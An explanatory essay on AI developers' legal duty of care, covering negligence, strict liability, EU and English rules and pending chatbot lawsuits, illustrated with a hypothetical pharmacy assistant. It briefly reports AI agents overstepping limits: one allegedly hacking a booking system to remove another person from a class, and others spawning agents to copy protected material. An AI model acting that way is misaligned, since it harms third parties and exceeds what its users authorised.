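# Duty of care in AI engineering: hazard analysis, red-teaming and continuous monitoring as legal requirements

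## What is a duty of care, and what would it ask of people who build AI?

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing foreseeable harm to others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, manufacturers to the people who use their goods, and hospitals to their patients. In countries whose legal systems descend from England's, the duty is mainly part of tort law, which lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them. Judges developed most of tort law case by case, and legislatures have since added to it.

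The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave the duty of care its modern form in 1932, in *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*. A manufacturer had sold a drink to a distributor in circumstances where nobody further along could discover a defect by inspecting it. A majority of the court, including the judge Atkin, held that the manufacturer still owed reasonable care to the person who finally drank it. In a passage that the Supreme Court of Western Australia reproduces on its website, Atkin wrote that people must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, and that a neighbour in law is anyone whom an act affects so closely that the person acting ought to have them in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot a question is in much the same position as that drinker, because they have probably never dealt with the company that made it and cannot look inside it.

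The meaning of "reasonable steps" is less settled for AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) name risk analysis, red-teaming and monitoring among the measures a law could require of AI firms. Risk analysis means working out in advance how a system could cause harm, red-teaming means attacking it before others do, and monitoring means watching it while it runs.

### The pharmacy assistant and the companies behind it

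Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant that answers questions about medicines and can send refill orders to the chain's branches. It handles 10 million conversations a month, so a mistake that occurs in one conversation in a million will occur about ten times a month. If the mistake is a wrong dose for a feverish child, even one occurrence could cause serious harm.

A model developer trained the assistant's general-purpose language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to reply in text. An application developer, a smaller software firm, connected the model to a database of medicines and to the ordering system, and wrote the model's instructions. The pharmacy chain bought the result and offered it to the public. Each company knows something the others do not. The model developer knows the model's general failings but may not know that the model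 is now advising eighty-year-olds on blood thinners. The application developer knows how an order gets from the chat window to the branch, and the chain hears the complaints.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that sets out how English law applies to new technologies, published a legal statement on how responsibility divides along such a chain, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts. According to Whittaker's summary in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. That exemption may be narrower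 than it sounds, because some uses, such as asking a chatbot about medicines, are easy to foresee.

The statement's closest parallel to the pharmacy is a hospital example, described in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026). A National Health Service trust buys an AI diagnostic tool, the tool harms a patient, and the trust tries to blame the developer. The defence fails because the trust has taken responsibility for the patient's care, including diagnosis, and cannot hand that duty to a supplier. A pharmacy chain would face a similar argument, although a court would first have to decide that it owes its customers the same kind of duty. According to the statement, the developer of a tool that reads medical scans may also owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. Pharmacy customers are much less able than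 radiologists to spot errors, which arguably strengthens the case for a duty.

The companies will normally divide the cost among themselves by contract. A customer may have no contract with the model developer, but the general duty of care applies without one. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

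### What an injured customer would have to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by falling below the standard of care, the level of precaution the law requires of someone who owes a duty. Courts have divided the claim into two to five elements, according to the University of British Columbia's wiki, but four is the usual number: duty, breach, causation and damage. The assistant might, for example, tell a customer on blood thinners that ibuprofen is also safe to take, and the customer might end up in hospital with internal bleeding.

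The customer must show that the defendant owed them a duty. This is often easy for a bodily injury, but harder when the loss is only money or distress. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Under existing American negligence law the developer is not liable, because the duty to avoid causing purely economic loss arises only in narrow circumstances. If the pharmacy assistant had merely talked its customer into forty dollars' worth of needless refills, a negligence claim against the model developer would probably fail for lack of a duty.

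The next element is breach, which means that the defendant took less care than the standard required. Courts judge this from precedent, expert evidence and industry practice, among other things. A bad answer is not automatically a breach, since a careful company can still produce a system that is sometimes wrong.

The customer must also have suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises. If the customer had read the dangerous answer and then asked a pharmacist, there would be no claim, however careless the companies had been. The other nine people who received the same answer that month but happened not to take the ibuprofen have no claim either. Negligence law therefore provides no remedy for much carelessness, and it applies to the rest only after somebody has been hurt.

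The breach must also have caused the damage. Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains that the injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and that the link must be direct enough to make liability fair, which usually excludes injuries that nobody could have anticipated. Causation could be in doubt because the customer might have taken the ibuprofen anyway, or because nobody kept a copy of the conversation. English courts can help with the second problem if the defendant's own breach has made the facts hard to prove, by reading the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the taskforce's statement extends this approach to an application developer that should have recorded certain inputs and did not.

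Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. The common example is the seller of a defective product. In the United States, it is an open question whether an AI model counts as a product, and in England pure software probably does not. Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers under current law. This makes it important what "reasonable care" requires.

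### One phrase, several obligations

Someone who calls for "a duty of care for AI" could be asking for quite different things.

They may mean the general duty in court-made law, the one Atkin described. It already exists, so no legislature has to act, and it is very broad. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine researchers who, while testing a model, prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The company might be liable for careless development even though it had not released or sold anything. But nobody knows exactly what the general duty requires of an AI developer until a court rules on it, and most claims settle before then.

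People may also use "duty of care" to mean a duty that a legislature writes into a statute. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to write and follow protocols embodying a "duty to take reasonable care", as quoted by the legal publication Lawfare. The duty was to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The bill's wording borrows from negligence law, but unlike a judge in a negligence case, a statute can specify in advance which companies owe the duty and which harms count, and it can let a public authority enforce the duty before anyone is injured. Several laws now in force require some version of hazard analysis, red-teaming and continuous monitoring, whether or not they use the words "duty of care".

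The last meaning is the professional standard, which binds doctors, lawyers and licensed engineers. The Congressional Research Service describes a doctor's duty as stricter than the ordinary one, because a doctor must meet the standard of care and prudence that prevails in the medical community. Whittaker notes that English courts look to what competent members of the profession ordinarily do, with help from expert witnesses and the guidance of professional bodies. Professionals who use AI are still bound by this standard, and can be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to check its output.

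The pharmacist must meet a professional standard, but if the assistant takes over half of the pharmacist's conversations, the engineers who built it owe, at most, ordinary reasonable care. Ramakrishnan cites two legal scholars, Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, who have suggested closing this gap with a standard for AI developers modelled on medical malpractice. But a professional standard depends on what competent colleagues do. AI development has far less than medicine in the way of licensing boards or a long record of argument about good practice, so a court might find little agreement on what competent developers do, or several conflicting views.

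### Results and processes

A law can require a company to achieve a result, such as keeping a pollutant below a limit or causing no harm. It can instead require the company to follow a process of analysing risks, testing for them, monitoring and making corrections. Hazard analysis, red-teaming and continuous monitoring are all process duties.

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A rule can prescribe what the firm does, such as installing particular equipment, or it can set a limit on the outcome. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, requiring the firm to find its own hazards and write its own controls. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works best when firms differ a lot and the regulator has trouble measuring the outcome.

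American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which don't reliably detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to use a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A plant must list the hazards at every stage of production, identify the points where it can control them, and set a limit for each point. It must also say how often it will check, decide in advance what it will do when a reading passes the limit, and keep records. The plant chooses its own limits and procedures without prior approval, but inspectors can read the plan, take their own samples and find the plant in violation. American regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants after the 1984 accident at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

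AI meets both of Coglianese and Lazer's conditions fairly well. The model inside the pharmacy assistant may also draft contracts and mark homework, so no single list of required features would suit all its uses. Fixed rules can also fail to prevent the harm they target. In Coglianese and Crum's example, a ban on racial variables would not stop a model from learning to discriminate by zip code. Outcomes are hard to measure too. A customer who bleeds after taking ibuprofen may never connect the bleeding with a chat three weeks earlier, in which case the pharmacy chain would never hear of it.

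The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* observes that it is inherently difficult to tell whether a rule is working when the catastrophes it is meant to prevent seldom happen anyway. Regulators could count near misses instead. The National Academies think such counts are useful for regulators and for firms assessing themselves, but warn that they may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to support an enforceable limit. Fining a pharmacy chain for each near miss it records would also discourage it from recording them.

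There is real evidence that process duties can work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws, and less foodborne illness after the food-safety rules came in. But these studies come from fields where emissions and illnesses can at least be measured. Coglianese and Crum also say that good results are never guaranteed, and the persistent worry about any process duty is that a firm will write an excellent plan and carry on as before.

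Result duties are still appropriate when the task is narrow and the test is clear. Coglianese and Crum would hold an AI-assisted car brake to the same performance test as any other brake. A rule that the pharmacy assistant must never send a refill order for an expired prescription is also a result duty, and anyone with access to the orders could check whether it was met.

### The three practices, and how they connect

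Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, with a record of the causes and controls of each. A hazard here is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. One hazard for the pharmacy is that its assistant gives an adult dose when the patient is a child. The cause might be that the customer never mentioned an age, and the control might be to make the assistant ask for one before giving any dose. The analysis should cover people as well as software. In 2018 a self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her reliably, and the human supervisor, whose job was to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have prompted more night-time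 testing. They have the benefit of hindsight, but a hazard analysis is meant to record conditions such as darkness and a bored supervisor.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that engineers can fix the faults. Ordinary testing, by contrast, mostly checks that a system does what it should when people use it as intended. Red-teamers take the listed hazards and try to bring them about. One might pose as a hurried parent who leaves out the child's age. Another might try to talk the assistant into refilling a strong painkiller two weeks early, first by pleading and then by claiming to be a doctor. A good red-teamer will also come across hazards that nobody had listed.

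Continuous monitoring is the ongoing observation of a running system, with set rules for who acts on a warning and how soon. These rules are easy to neglect, but a dashboard that nobody has to check is not enough. The pharmacy chain might track the refill orders that its branches reject, have pharmacists read a sample of conversations every day, give customers a way to report bad advice, and name a person who can switch off ordering within the hour.

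Hazard analysis, red-teaming and monitoring depend on one another. Without a hazard analysis, testers have only hunches about what to attack, and the people monitoring the live system don't know which signals matter. Without testing, the hazards listed in the analysis remain guesses. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a system in ways that neither the analysts nor the testers imagined, so the analysts have to revise their work as monitoring reveals new faults. The European Union's AI Act likewise describes risk management for high-risk systems as a "continuous iterative process".

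Suppose the chain's monitoring shows that customers who write in Spanish are asking for refills far too early. A pharmacist reads the conversations and finds that the assistant sometimes leaves an English word in a Spanish reply, such as "once" in an instruction to take one tablet once a day. In Spanish, *once* means eleven. Nobody had listed this hazard or tested for it. The chain can see the early refills but cannot change the assistant. The application developer can add an instruction or a filter that same afternoon, and should then add the hazard to its analysis and have its testers look for similar words in other languages. Only the model developer can retrain the model that mixes the languages, and it will not know that it needs to unless the chain or the application developer tells it.

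## How does a court judge whether an AI developer was careful enough?

In an American negligence case, a jury normally decides whether the defendant behaved as a reasonably prudent person would have. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that this standard is objective. An unpaid hobbyist and a well-paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, and neither could plead ignorance of a common technique. But no developer can take every possible precaution, so a court needs some way to decide which ones the developer owes.

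### Weighing the cost of a precaution

The best-known method comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss it would cause, *L*. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the useful comparison is with the part of the risk that the precaution removes. A company owes the precaution if

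*B* < (*P* without it − *P* with it) × *L*

Suppose the application developer behind the pharmacy assistant could spend $2 million a year on testing its advice about children's doses. A serious dosing fault that reached thousands of families would cause $300 million in losses, and the tests would cut the yearly chance of such a fault from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is 1% of $300 million, or $3 million a year. That is more than the tests cost, so a developer that skipped them looks negligent. If another $2 million of testing would only cut the chance from 1% to 0.7%, the expected saving would be $900,000, and the developer could reasonably stop after the first round.

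Nobody knows whether the yearly chance of a disaster without the tests is really 2%. The tests are worth their price only if they lower that chance by at least two-thirds of a percentage point. If the true chance is 0.5% and the tests halve it, they prevent $750,000 in expected harm a year, which is less than they cost, and the developer was right to skip them. Five years without a disaster would barely help to settle which figure is right, because such a record is about 90% likely if the yearly chance is 2% and about 98% likely if it is 0.5%. Each side's expert can defend a number, so the verdict may depend on which expert the jury believes.

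The problem is worse for a catastrophe. If the loss were $300 billion, tests that lowered the yearly chance by one in 100,000 would save the same $3 million, but no experiment could confirm a reduction that small. Hand conceded in a 1949 case, *Moisan v. Loftus*, that of the three quantities, only the burden of care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often even that could not.

The formula still helps show what the parties have to argue about. A hazard analysis is evidence of which losses the developer should have expected, and red-teaming results are evidence of how easily those losses could happen. The burden of precautions includes more than money. A very cautious assistant might refuse to discuss medicine doses with parents at two in the morning, and some of them would then guess the dose.

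### Custom, statutes and a company's own promises

Because these numbers are so uncertain, courts look at what other companies do. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following the custom is a weaker defence, as Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug companies did not supply them. Hand found the tugs' owners liable anyway. He wrote that what a trade commonly does is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices.

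An application developer therefore could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors also test only in English. But Choi adds that courts would not expect the developer to use research that is not yet well established in practice. Testing a chatbot in Spanish is inexpensive and anyone can do it, much like carrying a radio in 1928. Many other AI precautions are harder to judge because engineers disagree about how well they work, so a jury would again have to choose among experts. As Choi points out, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards agency, acknowledges in its risk management framework that there is no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risks.

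A statute can make the jury's task much easier. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if the defendant broke a law designed to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Suppose the pharmacy assistant violates state pharmacy law by ordering a refill on an expired prescription, and the patient takes a drug that their doctor had stopped. The patient's lawyer would hardly need to discuss probabilities. A law that requires model developers to publish a safety document would probably help this patient much less, since the developer could argue that the law was meant to inform the public, not to protect individual patients. A legislature can also impose a duty of reasonable care directly, as Colorado's did in 2024. But unless the legislature provides otherwise, a company that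 obeys every applicable regulation can still be negligent.

A company's own rules can also count against it. In *Negligence & AI*, Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, warns that plaintiffs may cite internal AI policies and aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. If the pharmacy chain promises on its website that pharmacists read a sample of conversations every day, but they stopped in March, a customer injured in April can cite the promise as evidence that the chain itself thought the precaution reasonable. Och advises companies to adopt realistic policies that they can show they have carried out, though a less scrupulous company might respond by promising less.

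Hazard analysis creates a similar dilemma. An entry reading "assistant gives an adult dose for a child" proves that the company foresaw the harm, which is very damaging if the company then did nothing. But a company with no analysis has little evidence to show a jury that it was careful. Ramakrishnan fears that the danger of creating damaging evidence will matter a great deal at the frontier, where developers who might be held liable have a reason not to investigate or disclose poorly understood risks. Society relies heavily on those developers to find the risks, so Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs the support of regulation, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

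### What stands in a plaintiff's way

An injured customer starts with very little evidence, because the companies hold the test results, the internal messages and the record of who approved the release. Och notes that a plaintiff can sue several companies without first knowing which one is responsible, then use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to find out who controlled what. But discovery is expensive, and the model may have changed since the injury, which makes it harder to establish which version gave the bad advice.

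Proving carelessness may not be enough, because the plaintiff must also show that it caused the injury. In the pharmacy example, the skipped tests would have halved the yearly chance of a disaster. If a disaster happens and the court knows nothing else, the chance that the tests would have prevented it is (2 − 1) ÷ 2, or exactly 50%. The plaintiff has to show more than 50%, so the developer could still win even though it failed the Hand formula by a million dollars a year.

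If the transcripts show a simple error about a toddler's weight, and the test plan would have covered hundreds of similar questions, the tests would very probably have caught it. A developer might answer that the fault appeared only after a long and unusual conversation that no tester would have tried. The argument then depends on what the tests would have covered, so a vague description of "safety testing" will not help either side much.

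Other people's acts, such as an unexpected crime by a stranger, can also make an injury too remote to blame on the defendant. According to Choi, a developer might make this argument when a user enters malicious prompts, although courts have sometimes held that hijackers are a foreseeable danger. The argument is stronger when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves quite differently. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect American states to disagree about misuse, as they already do about whether gun manufacturers are liable for shootings. AI companies have publicly warned about several kinds of misuse, which makes it harder for them to argue that those kinds were unforeseeable.

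A developer could try to blame the model. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates several other AI agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer did not choose the copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts map how each person and system contributed, and treat a system's safety architecture as indirect evidence of the care its makers took.

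Choi thinks that under existing law, a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls is still responsible if the general kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the system's exact behaviour was not. Ramakrishnan reports that a 2025 California law removes some of the doubt about this by barring defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Another obstacle is that negligence law imposes only a narrow duty to avoid purely financial loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. That person lost only a place and perhaps the price of it, so an American court would probably dismiss a negligence claim. Courts worry that liability for purely financial loss would have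 no limit, since one mistake can cost many people money. A minority of courts allow such claims where they can identify a limited group of victims, and Choi notes that data breaches have become an exception. Claims for emotional distress usually require some physical impact or symptom, though courts have relaxed this requirement somewhat.

American online services may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects them from being treated as the publisher of what their users write. Choi reports substantial doubt that the law covers a chatbot, because the system itself generates the text.

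### Two ways to adapt negligence law

Choi favors negligence law because it focuses on the conduct of the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. The European Union's AI Act sets obligations partly by a model's technical attributes, such as the computing power used in training, and product liability depends on whether the product was defective. In Choi's view, both draw attention away from those people, which lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. Engineers would not necessarily pay out of their own pockets under negligence law, because employers share liability for what employees do in the course of their work. A company might try to avoid that liability by giving the risky work to outside contractors.

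Choi is less sure that "reasonable care" is the right test for AI developers. Software engineers have argued for decades about what reasonable development looks like, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Choi therefore suggests that the customary standard used for doctors and lawyers may suit them better. An engineer would be liable for departing from an established practice, but not for following a minority school of thought. Experts would have to testify about what the field does, which would make its practices public. Courts could still punish developers for practices that nobody defends.

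This proposal's weakness is that it gives up the lesson of *The T.J. Hooper*. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they compete fiercely. If they all released models after a week of testing, a week could become the custom. Choi sees the community's small size as a reason to expect agreement on good methods, but a small community could just as easily agree on cheap ones. The customary standard seems safer where many independent practitioners can criticise one another and the profession has some power to expel its worst members.

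Ramakrishnan would keep the reasonable care standard and change the law around it in two places. Courts would widen the duty to cover some financial and emotional injuries. A developer would have to take care not to release an agent whose actions would count as a serious wrong, such as fraud, if a person had done them. The consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent could then sue for the lost money, and a child who suffered severe distress after a chatbot drew them into sexualised conversations could sue for that distress. Ramakrishnan also suggests that the wider duty could instead rest on the model's behaviour having violated clear safety expectations. The person in the fitness class might benefit too, since hacking is a crime, although a court might consider the loss too small to act on.

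The other change is a "malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. For example, a parent could present a transcript in which the pharmacy assistant recommended ten times the safe dose, and prove that the child took it and was injured. The developer could then explain itself, and the jury could still decide that it had been careful. Under a stronger version, which Ramakrishnan also discusses, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

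This would help people who cannot afford a long search through a company's records. It would also reward developers that had kept good records, which would be their main defence. The objection is that a malfunction is weaker evidence of carelessness in a language model than in a kettle, because even a carefully built assistant will occasionally say something terrible in 10 million conversations a month. Ramakrishnan limits the doctrine to behaviour that resembles an intentional wrong or clearly defeats legitimate expectations of safety. That excludes trivial errors, but the tenfold dose would qualify, and a jury that reads the transcript may give little weight to the millions of other conversations.

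### Should carelessness matter at all?

Under strict liability, the court would not ask whether the $2 million tests were worth buying. The developer would pay for the disaster either way, so it would have its own reason to buy any precaution that saved more than it cost. The main appeal is that the company, which knows the system best, has to estimate the probability of disaster instead of the jury.

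Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes applying an existing American doctrine to advanced AI. Under that doctrine, people who blast with dynamite or handle nuclear waste must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were, because these activities remain seriously risky even when everybody takes reasonable care. Porcaro argues that advanced AI poses the same kind of risk to digital infrastructure, since guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Under this proposal, the company hosting a model and the person using it could each be liable for the whole loss. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm, while a cyberattack often causes only financial loss or stolen data. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are reluctant to recognize new abnormally dangerous activities.

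The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* Ramakrishnan cites, would combine strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Because a company cannot pay more than it has, a developer worth $50 billion has no more financial reason to avoid causing $300 billion of harm than to avoid causing $50 billion. Weil would therefore let courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident if the conduct behind it had also risked a disaster too large to compensate. The developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it still had the money. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, so it would again face the problem of the unknown probability.

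Choi doubts that strict liability would produce much safety where developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a sensible cost. In that case it acts only as a penalty. Choi acknowledges that critics who think AI is not ready for public release might be content with that.

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that the developer does not collect. Even after the pharmacy tests, there is a 1% chance each year of a $300 million loss, so careful development still causes $3 million of expected harm a year. Strict liability shifts this loss from the victims, who bear it under negligence, to the companies. Suppose the assistant earns the companies $2.5 million a year after all other costs and saves customers another $5 million in time and unnecessary appointments. Strict liability would lead the companies to close it, and society would lose a service whose benefits exceed its harm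 by $4.5 million a year. If customers saved nothing, closing it would be right, but negligence law would keep it open. The choice between the two rules therefore depends a good deal on the size of these outside benefits, which are probably large for a medical assistant and much smaller for a tool that writes advertisements.

Interest in strict liability grew after several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into or misused outside systems. Kahn's Fortune article *Strict liability is gaining traction* (2026) reports three possible drawbacks, which are that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The threat to open-source AI arises because a developer that gives its model away cannot control what people do with it and earns nothing from them to cover the damages. Companies might enter their customers' markets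 because a model developer that had to pay for a pharmacy's mistakes, for example, might prefer to run the pharmacy service itself. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury. If the added safety is worth less than that increase, the rule harms the people it is supposed to protect.

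Strict liability has advantages when developers know their risks and can reduce them, mainly because courts don't have to make a calculation they do badly. These advantages are smaller when the risk is poorly understood or the possible loss exceeds the company's assets, both of which are common in frontier AI development.

### Europe's new rules for defective software

The European Union applies a form of strict liability to defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

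A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must take account of a system's ability to keep learning after its release. The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. This responsibility comes close to giving developers a legal reason to monitor software they still control.

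The directive also deals with the shortage of evidence. A court can order a company to disclose the evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume one if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule close to Ramakrishnan's proposal. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

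The directive covers death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. It also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business. A company can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer of a new kind of model would probably try this defence, although member states may restrict it. The European Commission separately proposed making negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

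### English law and the taskforce's statement

English law has no comparable rule for software supplied on its own. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce nevertheless thinks existing law is sufficient and sees no need for a special liability regime for AI, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The taskforce's statement, by Lavy and colleagues, divides responsibility among developers and users.

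Professionals can be negligent in how they use AI. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports the taskforce's view that in some circumstances they could also be negligent for not using it, as when a radiologist ignores a tool that would have found a cancer. The pharmacy chain's pharmacists could therefore face criticism for trusting the assistant too much, and perhaps one day for refusing to use it.

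Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable. The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that one could owe a duty because it created a source of danger by releasing a model without suitable safeguards when it knew how people could misuse it. It expects such cases to be rare and compares the developer to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman questions the comparison because misuse of an AI model could cause far more widespread harm than misuse of a knife. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. However, according to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also recognises that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops.

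English courts have a possible answer to the 50% problem. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), scientific knowledge could not establish what would have happened without the defendant's breach, and the House of Lords accepted that it was enough that the breach had materially increased the risk of injury. The developer that skipped the children's dosing tests would be an obvious candidate for this approach because it doubled the risk. Courts have so far confined the approach to personal injury, and a judge might refuse to apply it where better records could have settled the question. Mills & Reeve report that the taskforce sees no reason in principle why the approach could not apply to harm caused by AI.

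The taskforce also suggests that an application developer that has sent out updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care towards the people affected. This could discourage monitoring, because a developer might conclude that it is legally safer to leave its product alone. A&O Shearman thinks other pressures will probably outweigh this, because a court could find that failing to send an update was careless, and an unrepaired fault makes an injury more likely.

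### Where the lawsuits stand

Courts have had little chance so far to apply any of this to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI companion service after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, which means only that the claims were legally possible if the alleged facts were true. Ramakrishnan describes the court as the first to rule on whether an AI model can be a product. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no jury decided what reasonable care would have required. Kahn lists Character.AI's bankruptcy filing among the news of October 2026, and plaintiffs who win damages can collect only what the defendant can pay.

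In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Many similar claims followed, and the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against the company. On 1 December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on a single day in October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

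Another case closely resembles the pharmacy example. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, effectively practising medicine without a licence. If the allegations are true, the injury is physical and the danger of stopping such a drug is well known to doctors. The harder questions will be what OpenAI should have done to prevent the advice, and whether the woman would have reduced her medicine without it.

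Four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies on 12 November 2026 under a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want an order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Their suit does not depend on proving that a particular person died or fell ill.

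Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from the companies and their executives. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In a negligence case, such statements would help prove that harm was foreseeable, but here the plaintiffs use them to argue that the work should stop. They face a considerable obstacle, because private plaintiffs under this statute must show that the practice cost them money or property, and the worst harms they describe have not happened. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

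## How is a hazard analysis done for an AI system?

To show a court or a regulator that it looked for dangers in advance, a company needs a method for finding them. Engineers can start with the parts of a system and ask what happens when each one fails, start with an accident and work back to its causes, or start with the decisions that keep the system safe and look for ways they could go wrong. Engineers developed these methods for systems such as rockets, reactors and aircraft, and some suit a pharmacy chatbot better than others.

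### Starting from the parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team maps each step of a workflow and tries to predict how it could fail. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes how hospitals use FMEA for radiotherapy. The team gives each failure three scores, for how likely it is, how easily someone would detect it, and how severe the result would be if nobody did. Many teams then multiply the scores and work on the highest products first.

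When the pharmacy assistant looks up a prescription, it might retrieve an old record, because its database copies the branches' records only once a night. The customer might then receive a medicine that their doctor stopped that morning. On scales of 1 to 10, the team might give this failure 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 7 for difficulty of detection, then multiply these to get 189. A frozen chat window would score much lower, since everybody notices it and nobody is hurt. A sensible team also looks at severity on its own, because the combined score can be misleading. A rare fatal overdose with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60 points, the same as a common nuisance with scores of 3, 5 and 4.

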